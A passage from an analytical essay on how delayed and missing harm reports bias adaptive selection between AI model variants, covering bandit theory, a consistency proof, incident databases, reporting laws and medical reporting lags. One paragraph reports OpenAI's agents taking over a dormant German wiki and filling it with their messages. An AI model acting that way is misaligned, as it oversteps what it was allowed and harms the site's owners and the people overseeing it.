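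In an immature record, the count itself is wrong. The selector has recorded some harmful interactions as harmless, and has done so more often for the new variant than for the old one. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) state the general rule for models in which feedback that has not yet arrived counts as zero: the expected observed payoff of a past use is the arm's true mean multiplied by the probability that the delay has already ended. Both formulas above average that probability over B's interactions. With steady traffic, the average approaches 1 slowly, taking 80 weeks to reach 95% in the example.

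Dilution by growth follows from the same rule, but it does not go away as the variant ages. A variant whose traffic has grown by 28% a week for a year still has a reported share of one half. Dilution can also affect an established variant, for instance if the company suddenly opens it to a large new group of users. In their proof, Manegueu and colleagues bound the error by assuming the worst case, in which all of an arm's uses fall in the most recent rounds. A brand-new variant is in exactly that position, and a fast-growing one is close to it.

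Lancewicki and colleagues separate delay that only withholds information from delay that biases it. If the delay depends on the outcome, the observed averages can rank the arms in the wrong order. They class the model of Vernade and colleagues, in which the algorithm cannot distinguish a zero from a missing outcome, as a special form of this problem. The feedback in the running example is therefore biased, even though both variants have the same reporting delay and every harmed user eventually reports.

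### A variant on its way out

If the company divides this week's reports by this week's interactions, the error reverses for a variant that is losing traffic. This week's reports mostly concern conversations from earlier weeks, when the number of interactions may have been quite different. Goldwasser's formula for the bias of such ratios, applied to reports and interactions from the same week, gives a rate that is too low while traffic rises and too high while it falls. The weekly rate does approach its final value sooner than the cumulative rate. On steady traffic, B's weekly rate passes 1 per 1,000 after 2.8 weeks, and its cumulative rate does so after 6.4 weeks.

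If A's traffic shrinks at a continuous rate d per week, its weekly rate settles at its true rate multiplied by 0.25/(0.25 − d). A decline of about 12% a week would make the weekly rate twice the true rate, so A would look as harmful as B really is. If the decline is faster than about 22% a week, the weekly rate keeps climbing.

One week after the sudden switch described above, reports about A are still arriving at about 740 a week, nearly all from the time when it had most of the traffic. A now has only 100,000 interactions a week, so its weekly rate is 7.4 reports per 1,000 interactions, compared with 0.58 for B. Staff who checked a weekly dashboard to see whether the switch had gone well would see A, the safer variant, appear about thirteen times as harmful as B. The two rates would not cross until about nine weeks after the switch.

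A similar false alarm appeared in American COVID-19 data. Goldwasser examined a common measure that divides deaths by hospital admissions about 20 days earlier. Admissions fell from over 20,000 a day in mid-January 2022 to about 1,500 by 1 April. Later that spring, the measure climbed towards 30%, while the benchmark fell from about 15% to 9%. Part of the error came from the falling fatality rate. The rest arose because the assumed lag of 20 days was too short, so late deaths from the peak were divided by the much smaller number of admissions that followed it.

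Reports of harm from a medicine can also keep arriving years after people stop taking it. The manufacturer of the painkiller rofecoxib withdrew it in September 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found 2,422 reports of heart attacks linked to it in the World Health Organization's database. In 2,260 of these (93%), the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but was reported afterwards, with large peaks in 2006 and 2008. Patadia and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to publicity and suggest that lawsuits may have contributed, so ordinary delay explains only part of it. Whatever the cause, the reports that arrived in 2006 could not be used to calculate a current rate of harm, because the drug no longer had any users.

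Ghubade and Shukla (2026), in *Assessing safety trends of withdrawn medications*, examined cumulative reports for 39 withdrawn drugs and found that reports levelled off as expected after withdrawal for fewer than half of them. This is weaker evidence, because some of the drugs, such as the sleeping pill temazepam, remained on sale in some places. Still, a company that retires a model should expect reports about it to continue and assign each one to the date of the conversation rather than the date of the report.

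### Why random assignment does not correct the count

Randomly assigning users to A or B makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in harm is due to the variants. But it does not make harm reports arrive sooner, and a selector that treats the absence of a report as a sign of safety will still do so when users are assigned at random.

More data does not help either. Suppose B's traffic is doubling every week and B has had a million randomly assigned interactions. The company would have received about 530 reports, give or take about 23 by chance, compared with about 1,000 from the same number of mature interactions with A. By an ordinary significance test, this would be overwhelming evidence that B is safer. A larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to 0.53 per 1,000, when B's true rate is 2 per 1,000.

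Comparing interactions of the same age protects the ranking. If the company had split users evenly between A and B from the day B launched, and had ignored its earlier data on A, both rates would have been too low by the same factor. At week 2, A would have shown 0.21 harms per 1,000 and B 0.43, which is the right order. An A/B test with a fixed split keeps the ages matched automatically, but an adaptive selector loses the match as soon as it changes the split, because the variant gaining traffic then has the more recent record.

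The log still contains the information needed for a fair comparison. In the week after the sudden switch, the selector randomly assigned 100,000 users to A and 900,000 to B. By the end of that week, those users had reported about 0.12 harms per 1,000 for A and 0.23 for B, which is again the right order. But the selector averages all of a variant's past interactions, whatever their dates, and gets 1.0 for A and 0.62 for B.

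In this example, the selector returns to A because reports about B accumulate until its observed rate passes 1. A purely greedy selector would switch back at about the same time, so exploration isn't what corrects the mistake. Exploration matters more when the distortion makes a safe variant look dangerous. If the company relied on weekly figures and stopped using A altogether, it would still receive old reports about A but have no new interactions to compare them with. Keeping A at 10% of traffic provides new interactions while the backlog runs out, and A's weekly rate falls back towards 1. Both recoveries depend on harmed users eventually reporting. If users never reported a large enough share of B's harms, B's observed rate could stay below A's permanently, however long the selector explored.

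## What does the theorem on randomised assignment guarantee, and how is it proved?

Arya and Yang's theorem for late outcomes allows most outcomes to arrive very late or never, provided that enough arrive in total and that the delays are unrelated to everything else. The condition on delays is much stronger than the mild condition on numbers, and the published list of assumptions leaves out one part of the delay condition.

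### The condition

The theorem applies to the epsilon-greedy selector described earlier, with each variant's rewards averaged within cells of similar context. Its main condition is

h_n^d × π_n² × Q_n / log n → ∞, where Q_n = G_1(n−1) + G_2(n−2) + … + G_n(0)

Time is measured in interactions, and n is the number so far. G_j(n−j) is the probability that the outcome of interaction j has arrived by interaction n. The sum of these probabilities over j, Q_n, is the expected number of outcomes the selector has by then. The exploration probability is still π_n. The context has d variables, each scaled between 0 and 1, and its range is divided into cells of width h_n. With two variables and a width of 0.1, there are 100 cells.

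If contexts are spread evenly, each cell receives a share h_n^d of the users, so the expected number of outcomes per cell is h_n^d × Q_n. Multiplying this by π_n gives roughly the number from a variant that does not currently look best. With a million outcomes, 100 cells and an exploration probability of 3%, that is 300 outcomes per cell. The formula also includes a second factor of π_n and a division by log n, which come from the proof.

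The company chooses h_n and π_n in advance. Like π_n, h_n must shrink to zero, because cells that stayed wide would group users for whom different variants are best. The condition limits how fast they can shrink. In the running example, the harm rates do not depend on context, so one cell is enough and the condition becomes π_n² × Q_n / log n → ∞.

### The assumptions

| Subject | Assumption | Meaning for model variants |
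|---|---|---|
| Mean rewards | They are continuous functions of the context and never negative; the largest gap, D, is finite; the best variant's average reward is above zero | Similar users asking similar things face similar risks; the rest holds automatically for a reward of 0 or 1 |
| Contexts | They are independent draws from one distribution, whose density lies between two positive constants | Every kind of user and request keeps turning up |
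| Noise (an outcome minus its mean) | E\|noise\|^m ≤ (m!/2) v² c^(m−2) for every whole number m ≥ 2 and some constants v and c | Extreme outcomes are rare; this holds automatically for a reward of 0 or 1 |
| Independence | Delays are independent of each other, of the variant and of the context | Knowing the variant, the user or the request does not help to predict how long an outcome will take |
| Number of outcomes | Q_n grows at least as fast as n^α (log n)^β, with α > 0, or with α = 0 and β > 1 | Outcomes keep arriving, though perhaps very slowly |

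The delay distribution may differ from one interaction to the next, so the theorem still holds when outcomes arrive faster in some months than in others.

An "outcome" here can be harmful or harmless. The selector leaves an interaction out of its averages until the outcome is known. The theorem does not cover the selector in the previous section, which counted interactions without a harm report as safe. To apply the theorem as written, a company would also have to hear from users who came to no harm, for example by asking them.

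### The proof, step by step

Arya and Yang closely follow Yang and Zhu's proof but replace n with Q_n, the expected number of outcomes that have arrived.

The first step of the proof is to show that outcomes accumulate in every cell. Let p be the lowest value of the context density. The chance that interaction j falls in a given cell is at least p × h_n^d. Because the delay is independent of the context, the chance that it falls in the cell and its outcome has arrived is at least p × h_n^d × G_j(n−j). Summing over all interactions gives an expected count of at least p × h_n^d × Q_n. A version of Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of random quantities is far from its expected value, then shows that the cell holds fewer than half that many arrived outcomes with probability at most exp(−3p h_n^d Q_n / 28).

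Each variant must also supply enough of those outcomes. Since π_n only shrinks, the selector has assigned each variant with probability at least π_n at every interaction so far. If a cell holds N outcomes, a given variant has therefore supplied more than N × π_n / 2 of them, except with probability at most exp(−3Nπ_n / 28). This step requires delays to be independent of the variant. Otherwise the selector could keep assigning users to a variant without their outcomes ever arriving.

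The next step shows that the estimates converge. A cell's average can be wrong because the true mean reward varies within the cell, or because of noise. The variation within a cell vanishes as the cells get narrower, since mean rewards are continuous. As for the noise, the probability that it shifts a variant's average by more than a tolerance ε is at most

2 exp( −N π_n² ε² / (8v² + 4cπ_nε) )

The first step showed that N is at least a fixed multiple of h_n^d × Q_n. The exponent is therefore at least a fixed multiple of h_n^d × π_n² × Q_n, which by the main condition eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The probability of an error in a given cell is then smaller than 1/n³. The condition also implies that there are eventually fewer than n cells, so the probability of an error in at least one cell is below 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so by the Borel–Cantelli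 lemma, with probability 1, errors occur for only finitely many n. After the last of these, no variant's estimate in any cell is wrong by more than ε.

It remains to show that R_n, the ratio of the reward earned to the best attainable, tends to 1. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth. If the selector prefers the wrong variant, that variant's estimate must be at least as high as the best variant's, so its true mean reward can be at most 2ε lower. In the running example, once both estimates stay within less than 0.0005 of the truth, which is half the gap, A always looks best, and only exploration still sends users to B. The full inequality is

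1 − R_n ≤ (D × m_0/n + 2 × average estimation error + D × share of exploratory assignments) / average best reward

where m_0 is the number of interactions before the selector has at least one outcome from each variant. The first term vanishes as n grows, the second vanishes by the previous step, and the third vanishes because π_n tends to zero.

The Borel–Cantelli step guarantees that the errors eventually stop, but it gives no date by which they will.

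### How few outcomes are enough

Suppose that only 1% of outcomes arrive within a fixed number of interactions, k, and the other 99% never arrive. Every interaction older than k then contributes at least 0.01 to Q_n, so Q_n is at least 0.01 × (n − k), which grows in proportion to n. With a single cell and π_n = n^(−1/4), the condition becomes 0.01 × n^(1/2) / log n → ∞, which holds. Losing 99% of the outcomes therefore slows the selector but does not change its limit.

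The clock counts interactions rather than weeks, so a four-week delay gets longer as traffic grows. At a million interactions a week, it lasts four million interactions. Under steady exponential growth, Q_n still grows in proportion to n. For example, if traffic grows by 28% a week, about 37% of all interactions are always more than four weeks old. If 1% of outcomes arrive within four weeks, the selector has at least 0.37% of all outcomes. The same growth rate halved B's observed harm rate in the previous section. That error came from counting interactions without a harm report as safe, and the condition on Q_n doesn't prevent it.

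The number of outcomes, Q_n, may grow far more slowly than the number of interactions, n. Arya and Yang allow Q_n to grow like (log n)^β for any β above 1. They had in mind diseases such as diabetes, where a trial that measures survival may wait decades for most of its results. With β = 2, Q_n is about 190 after the first million interactions and 340 after the first 100 million.

Outcomes this scarce require much more exploration. The paper suggests exploring with probability π_n = (log n)^(−(β−1)/(2+d)), which would still make the selector strongly consistent under the theorem. With β = 2 and one context variable, the exploration probability is still 42% at one million interactions and 38% at 100 million. If A looked best throughout, this schedule would cause about 430 extra harms in the first million interactions, compared with 500 if users were split evenly.

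The company also has to know roughly how many outcomes to expect before it can choose a suitable schedule. Arya and Yang acknowledge that they assume some knowledge of the delays, and suggest that a company with little such knowledge might need a method that updates its estimate of the delays as it runs.

### The independence assumptions

The proof uses each part of the independence assumption at a particular step. Because the delays are independent of the context and the variant, every cell fills up and each variant supplies its share of the arrivals. Because the delays are also independent of each other, the number of arrivals stays close to its expected value. A news story that prompted thousands of people to report at once would violate this last condition.

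The proof requires only that the delay of an interaction's harm report be independent of the variant assigned in that same interaction. The selector's later choices inevitably depend on earlier delays, because it acts on the reports that have arrived so far.

The list does not mention the outcome. To bound the noise, Arya and Yang take as given which outcomes have arrived and apply an inequality for noise that averages zero. The noise averages zero over all interactions by definition, but over the interactions whose outcomes have arrived it does so only if arrival is unrelated to the outcome. If harmful outcomes tend to arrive later than harmless ones, or less often, the outcomes received so far contain too few harms. The averages may still converge, but to the wrong numbers, and the last step of the proof then fails.

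The proof therefore also needs to assume that delays are independent of rewards. The version that Arya and Yang published in *Statistics and Probability Letters* gives the same list of assumptions and also omits this one. The gap is easy to overlook in their medical examples, although survival time, which they use to illustrate long delays, clearly violates the assumption. A patient who dies early produces an early result, so the delay is the outcome. Harm reports violate the assumption just as directly, because a user who comes to no harm usually has nothing to report.

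### The simulation

Arya and Yang's simulation of three arms over 10,000 rounds used artificial data with two context variables and kept the first 30 rounds for initialisation. The mean rewards were smooth functions of the context, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared immediate outcomes with outcomes under four kinds of delay.

| Scenario | Delay | Outcomes that never arrive during the run |
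|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | None |
| Delay 1 | Geometric, about three rounds on average | Almost none |
| Delay 2 | As in Delay 1 | Every fifth |
| Delay 3 | 70% of outcomes are late, by about 1,200 rounds on average | Some of the most recent |
| Delay 4 | As in Delay 1 for those that arrive | 90% in the first quarter of the run, rising to 96% in the last |

Regret per round was higher when delays were more severe, and highest when many outcomes never arrived. It followed similar paths in the scenarios where a substantial number of outcomes arrived. Regret was also higher when the cells shrank quickly, especially under Delay 4, when the selector received only about 640 of the 10,000 outcomes. Arya and Yang suggest that the combination of quickly shrinking cells and so few outcomes may have violated their condition.

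The published figure shows a single run of each scenario. In *Contextual Bandits with Delayed Feedback Using Randomized Allocation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, Arya (2020) averaged 60 runs and found similar trends. The best schedule tried in the thesis was π_n = (log n)^(−2), which leads to much less exploration than n^(−1/4) at these sample sizes. At round 10,000, the rates are about 1.2% and 10%, respectively.

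These results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about harm reports. The simulated problem was easier than the running example because the best two arms differed by about 0.08 in the middle of the context space. Distinguishing them there took roughly a thirty-fifth of the outcomes needed to distinguish A from B. Arya and Yang also generated every delay without regard to the reward, so the simulation could not test what happens when the missing assumption fails.

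The 10,000 rounds are also far from the limit that the theorem describes. With prompt outcomes, two context variables, and the settings π_n = n^(−1/4) and h_n = n^(−1/6), the theorem requires n^(1/6) / log n to tend to infinity. This ratio is about 0.5 at round 10,000 and does not reach 1 until about 24 million rounds. The selector did reasonably well long before then, so the condition is a poor guide to the selector's performance in practice.

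### When should exploration shrink?

When outcomes arrive late, the exploration probability can shrink with every interaction or only when an outcome arrives. Arya and Yang (2020) compare these two schedules in *To update or not to update?*. The selector explores with probability π_n at interaction n under the per-interaction schedule, and with probability π_τ under the per-outcome schedule, where τ is the number of outcomes received so far. For example, if a company has served 10,000 users and received outcomes from 100 of them, setting π_n = n^(−1/4) gives an exploration probability of 10% under the per-interaction schedule and 32% under the per-outcome schedule.

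In both versions, the cells narrow only when outcomes arrive. Otherwise the selector would divide the context space into more and more cells without the data to fill them.

Let q(n) be a lower bound on the growth of the expected number of outcomes by interaction n. The sufficient conditions for strong consistency are

per-interaction schedule: h_q(n)^d × π_n² × q(n) / log n → ∞

per-outcome schedule: h_q(n)^d × π_q(n)² × q(n) / log n → ∞

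There are never more outcomes than interactions, so π_q(n) is at least as large as π_n, and the per-outcome condition holds whenever the per-interaction condition does. This matches the paper's abstract, where consistency holds more widely for the per-outcome schedule, but a sentence in the body reverses the implication, apparently by mistake.

The theorem's conditions contain a second slip. The preprint and journal-format manuscript of Arya and Yang's *To update or not to update?* and Arya's thesis all print the exponent of the cell width as 2. In all three, the proof ends with the exponent d, which must be correct because a cell of width h in d dimensions has volume h^d. The two exponents are equal when there are two context variables, as in the simulations. With three or more, the printed condition is too weak to support the proof, and a company that relied on it could make its cells too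 narrow.

An extreme case shows how the schedules differ. Suppose there is no context and outcomes arrive only for interactions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the selector has about n^(1/2) outcomes by interaction n. Let the schedule be π_n = n^(−1/3). For the per-interaction version, π_n² × q(n) is n^(−2/3) × n^(1/2) = n^(−1/6), which shrinks, so the condition fails. For the per-outcome version, the exploration probability is (n^(1/2))^(−1/3) = n^(−1/6), and its square times n^(1/2) is n^(1/6), which grows faster than log n, so the condition holds.

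| After one million interactions | Per-interaction | Per-outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Current exploration probability | 1% | 10% |
| Exploratory assignments so far | about 15,000 | about 120,000 |
| Exploratory assignments with a known outcome | about 28 | about 150 |
| Extra harms, if A has always looked best | about 15 | about 120 |

The per-outcome schedule yields about five times as much evidence on the less favoured variant, but it also leads to about eight times as many extra harms. When outcomes are scarce, it keeps exposing people to the variant that looks worse, even though most of these exposures provide little evidence.

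The same trade-off appears when a fixed share of outcomes arrives. If that share is 1%, the per-outcome version of n^(−1/4) explores about 3.2 times as often as the per-interaction version, which means about 133 extra harms instead of 42 in the first million interactions. Both versions satisfy the condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Arya and Yang give a similar calculation for 10,000 rounds with a quarter of the outcomes received. With two arms, the per-outcome schedule uses an extra 2% to 23% of all rounds for exploration, depending on when the outcomes arrive.

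Their simulations show when the extra exploration lowers regret. They ran four problems for 8,000 rounds, averaged over 60 repetitions, with the two most severe kinds of delay from the first paper. The per-interaction schedule had lower regret when one arm was clearly better everywhere, and when each of three arms was clearly better in its own large region. The per-outcome schedule did better when the best arm alternated rapidly across the context space. It also did better when one arm was best almost everywhere but the other gave a reward up to 200 times as large in a region covering half a per cent of one variable's range.

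The running example resembles the first of these problems because A is safer in every context, so it favours the per-interaction schedule. The problem with the sliver would be a better comparison if the two variants were equally safe except on one rare subject, such as combining particular medicines. Even then, the simulation exaggerates the benefit, because it uses a payoff of 200, which is impossible when the reward is 0 or 1. A company that feared such a case would need the extra exploration only for the rare subject. Arya and Yang propose schedules that adapt locally in this way as future work.

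### Is the square of π_n necessary?

The factor π_n² makes the condition much stricter than it would be if it depended only on the number of outcomes. If a cell holds N outcomes, exploration supplies at least about N × π_n from each variant. The error of an average usually depends on how many outcomes go into it, so one would expect π_n to appear only to the first power.

The square comes from the way Arya and Yang bound the noise. They add up the noise over all N outcomes in the cell and count it as zero whenever the outcome came from another variant. The inequality they then apply, which they take from Yang and Zhu, allows for as much random variation as if all N terms were noisy. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of noisy terms. The proof thus allows for noise of order √N, although a variant used only for exploration produces noise of order √(Nπ_n).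 Divided by the Nπ_n outcomes in the average, these give

error allowed for in the proof: 1 / (π_n√N)

actual error: 1 / √(Nπ_n)

For the first to vanish, N × π_n² must grow without limit. For the second, N × π_n is enough.

A standard martingale inequality, based only on the variant's own outcomes, bounds the probability that a variant has at least m outcomes and their average noise exceeds ε by exp(−mε² / (2v² + 2cε)). Replacing just one inequality in Arya and Yang's proof with this bound, with m set to Nπ_n/2, proves the theorem under the weaker condition h_n^d × π_n × Q_n / log n → ∞. Arya and Yang do not state this version.

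Arya and Yang's results also suggest that the exponent depends on the method of proof. They prove consistency for kernel regression as well, which replaces cells with a weighted average of nearby past interactions, and there the condition contains π_n⁴. Without context, the cell method and kernel regression both reduce to a plain average of each variant's outcomes. The selector is then the same, but the proof for cells requires π_n² and the proof for kernel regression requires π_n⁴. With prompt outcomes, π_n = n^(−1/4) satisfies the first condition but not the second. In Arya's thesis, the bounds on the kernel estimate's error after a finite number of interactions contain π_n only to the first power. These bounds hold with high probability at a given context, so they do not by themselves prove strong consistency, but they also suggest that the exponent depends on the proof.

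The difference is large when harms are rare. In the running example, with prompt outcomes and π_n = n^(−1/4), the bound with the squared factor requires about 56 billion interactions to guarantee a 95% chance that B's estimated harm rate is within 0.0005 of the truth. With the first power, the bound requires about 6.4 million, even though the selector behaves identically in both calculations.

Even the condition with the first power is stronger than a selector without context needs. Its averages converge as long as the number of known outcomes from each variant grows without limit, however slowly. When outcomes arrive without delay, that requires only that the sum π_1 + π_2 + π_3 + … be infinite, which is true even of π_n = 1/n. Arya and Yang cite earlier work by Yang and Zhu and by Qian and Yang for the necessity of an infinite sum. If the sum were finite, the selector would explore only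 finitely many times.

The per-interaction schedule n^(−1/3) is therefore consistent in the extreme case with n^(1/2) outcomes, even though it fails the published condition. The number of known exploratory outcomes keeps growing, from about 28 at one million interactions to about 62 at 100 million. A schedule that falls faster can be inconsistent. Arya and Yang argue that π_n = n^(−1/2) would be, because exploration would yield only finitely many known outcomes. But they space the outcomes evenly up to each n, which no single stream of n^(1/2) outcomes can do for every n. If outcomes come from interactions 1, 4, 9 and so on, the number of known exploratory outcomes under this schedule still grows without limit, though only to about 7 at one million interactions and 10 at 100 million. With π_n = n^(−2/3), the expected number never exceeds 4, and the selector can stay on the wrong variant for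 ever.

A company that followed the published condition in this case would need a schedule that shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), and so would make more than 42,000 exploratory assignments in the first million interactions. With n^(−1/2) it would make about 2,000, and its choice would still be consistent in the limit. But it would learn only 7 outcomes from those assignments, too few to distinguish A from B.

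## How late are harm reports, and how many never come?

No AI company appears to have published how long harm reports take to reach it, or what share of harmed users ever send one. The running example assumed that reports take four weeks on average and that every harm is reported, but no data support either assumption. Researchers have measured related delays, such as the time from an AI incident to a press article, or from a drug's side effect to the manufacturer hearing of it. Each covers only part of the time between a conversation and a harm report being counted against a variant.

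### From a conversation to a count

Suppose variant B wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe to combine. The harm may appear that evening or after weeks of taking both. Someone then has to recognise that the answer caused it, but a user who trusted the answer may attribute the symptoms to the original illness. The user, a relative or a doctor has to tell the company, and the company has to identify the variant that gave the answer.

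The delays at these stages add up, while the chances of getting through them multiply:

share of harms counted = share recognised × share of those reported × share of those traced to a variant

If people recognised half of all harms and reported a third of those, and the company traced four-fifths of the reports, the selector would count about 13% of harms. B causes 2,000 harms per million interactions, so the selector would count about 270 of them. These shares are invented, since nobody seems to have measured any of them for a chatbot.

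Automatic monitoring catches some failures before anyone complains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors would probably miss a larger share of the harms considered here, because they can track what happens inside a cloud service but not what a user does after closing the chat.

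Tracing a report to a variant should be the easiest stage, because the company keeps logs. If the user complains inside the app, the complaint can include the conversation, and the company can look up the variant in its log. A report that comes through a newspaper or a lawyer may give only the product's name and a rough date, which is enough if the company was using a single version at the time, but not if it was splitting traffic between A and B. The company must also still have the log. With the exponential delays of the running example, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not trace about 34% of the reports.

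Random assignment makes it easier to compare the harm that two variants cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that blaming a system for a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which may be impossible to establish in a single case. A company that assigns users at random does not need to establish it. Illnesses unrelated to the chatbot will be about as common among users of A as among users of B, so the company can count every report and compare the rates. The unrelated reports add noise to the comparison but don't bias it towards either variant.

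### What the legal deadlines cover

The EU and California both set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, counted from when the company learns of the incident. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

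Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It is uncertain whether the postponement formally includes Article 73, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so its deadlines will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

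A separate rule, already in force, covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of such models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" if the models pose systemic risk (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines. Signatories must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. The AI Office will also supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

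California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report certain incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the incidents it covers, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and injury from a loss of control over a model. A user's illness after a wrong answer about medicines would not normally qualify.

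| Rule | Whom it binds | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15, 10 or 2 days | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days | In use, voluntary |
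| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days or 24 hours | In force |

These deadlines limit the time between a company learning of a harm and telling an authority. They don't bring reports to the selector any sooner, because the selector belongs to the company and can use a report on the day it arrives. A company could hear of a death two years after the conversation, notify the authority nine days later and still be on time. The code of practice might also shorten the stages before the company learns of a harm, because signatories must give users clear channels for reporting and watch the news and incident databases.

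A reporting deadline can start earlier, from the harm itself, if the harm is obvious. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies testing self-driving cars in California must report a collision within ten days of when it happens. These companies know where their cars are and when they hit something, but a chatbot company has no such knowledge of its users, so it could not meet such a deadline.

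Outsiders can learn little about timing from the reports that companies do file. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their messages. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report, but neither has disclosed when. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything publicly. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the several months between the event and the confirmation passed before the company knew. The case is also a poor guide to harm reports from users, because Hennis doubts that it met the legal definition of a serious incident.

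### What AI incident databases show

The largest collections of dated AI harms are public databases, compiled mostly from news coverage. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of them in *Whose Risks Count?* and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Fewer than half had a recorded date for when the harm began. Among those that also had a date under which the database lists the incident, the listed date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The gap was 5 days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter.

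The median is more than four times the average interval between OpenAI's changes to its Instant models in early 2026. But it does not measure how late companies learned of the problems. A company may have received complaints long before a journalist wrote about a problem, or it may have learned of it from the article. The dating method also lengthens some gaps, because Allmendinger and colleagues treat a long-running episode as one incident that starts with the first harm, and they date a harm to 1 January if they know only the year it began.

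The spread may be more informative than the median. With the exponential delays of the running example, the slowest quarter of reports take at least 4.8 times as long as the quickest quarter. In the databases the ratio is 97. Part of this spread comes from mixing very different kinds of incident. Abraham and colleagues studied lags from incident to report in the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources. For deepfakes, which are often public as soon as someone posts them, the median lag since 2021 was one day. For self-driving cars the mean was 170 days, but a few extremely long lags can raise a mean far above the median. The curve they fitted to the self-driving lags has a median of about 17 days. Reports of harm from a chatbot's medical advice could well take longer than either, because such harm leaves no video or wreckage.

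These figures cover only incidents that someone wrote about. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases based on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes under-reporting as systemic. It therefore treats a database's count as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if the database counts some incidents twice.

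California's mandatory collision reports, which do not depend on journalists, allow a direct check on the AI Incident Database's coverage of self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts from the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 self-driving incidents in a month, whereas the state received up to 22 collision reports, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting one series to allow for late press coverage helped little. The best shift, two months, raised the correlation to just 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Lateness therefore cannot explain most of the mismatch, and the most likely cause is that many minor collisions never made the news.

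Reports can increase even when harm falls. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the number of self-driving incidents in the database rose because of the publicity. The rise was small and not statistically significant, but someone relying on the database could not have told that Cruise's cars had stopped operating.

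The databases are even less useful for choosing between variants, because they rarely identify the variant involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the main fields of the AI Incident Database, which include the incident date, each article's publication date and the alleged developer, but not the model version. Paeth and colleagues note that a long incident may involve several iterations of a model, and that articles often omit the technical details needed to tell similar cases apart. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 of their incidents as malicious use, and the records for 1,706 of these did not even name a company that had provided or deployed the system.

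Official reports should be better because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form for serious incidents asks for the software version and the date of detection. But regulators will receive only the serious cases, and a version number identifies the variant only if the company numbers A and B differently.

### What medicine has measured

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning of them. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked compliance using 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the report arrived. BMJ Group summarises the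 results in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

| Time from manufacturer's notification to FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

At least 13.5% of the reports were late, and two-thirds of the late ones took more than six months. BMJ Group's summary opens with a figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but that figure includes the undated reports. If every undated report was late, the late share would be 29%.

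Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the riskiest class of device and 6.9% for the least risky. Of all reports of deaths, 7.4% were late, compared with 12.8% for injuries and 14.0% for malfunctions. The study's data cannot show why manufacturers were late, and the dates came from the manufacturers.

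Everhart and colleagues measured only the time after the manufacturer knew. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) covers an earlier period, from the start of a side effect to the report's arrival at the manufacturer. It uses 5,967 reports about five drugs from one manufacturer, covering the first two years on the market. In Japan, sales representatives regularly visit hospitals during the first six months after a new drug's launch to collect reports of side effects. For all five drugs, the share of reactions reported within two weeks was higher during those six months than in the following six.

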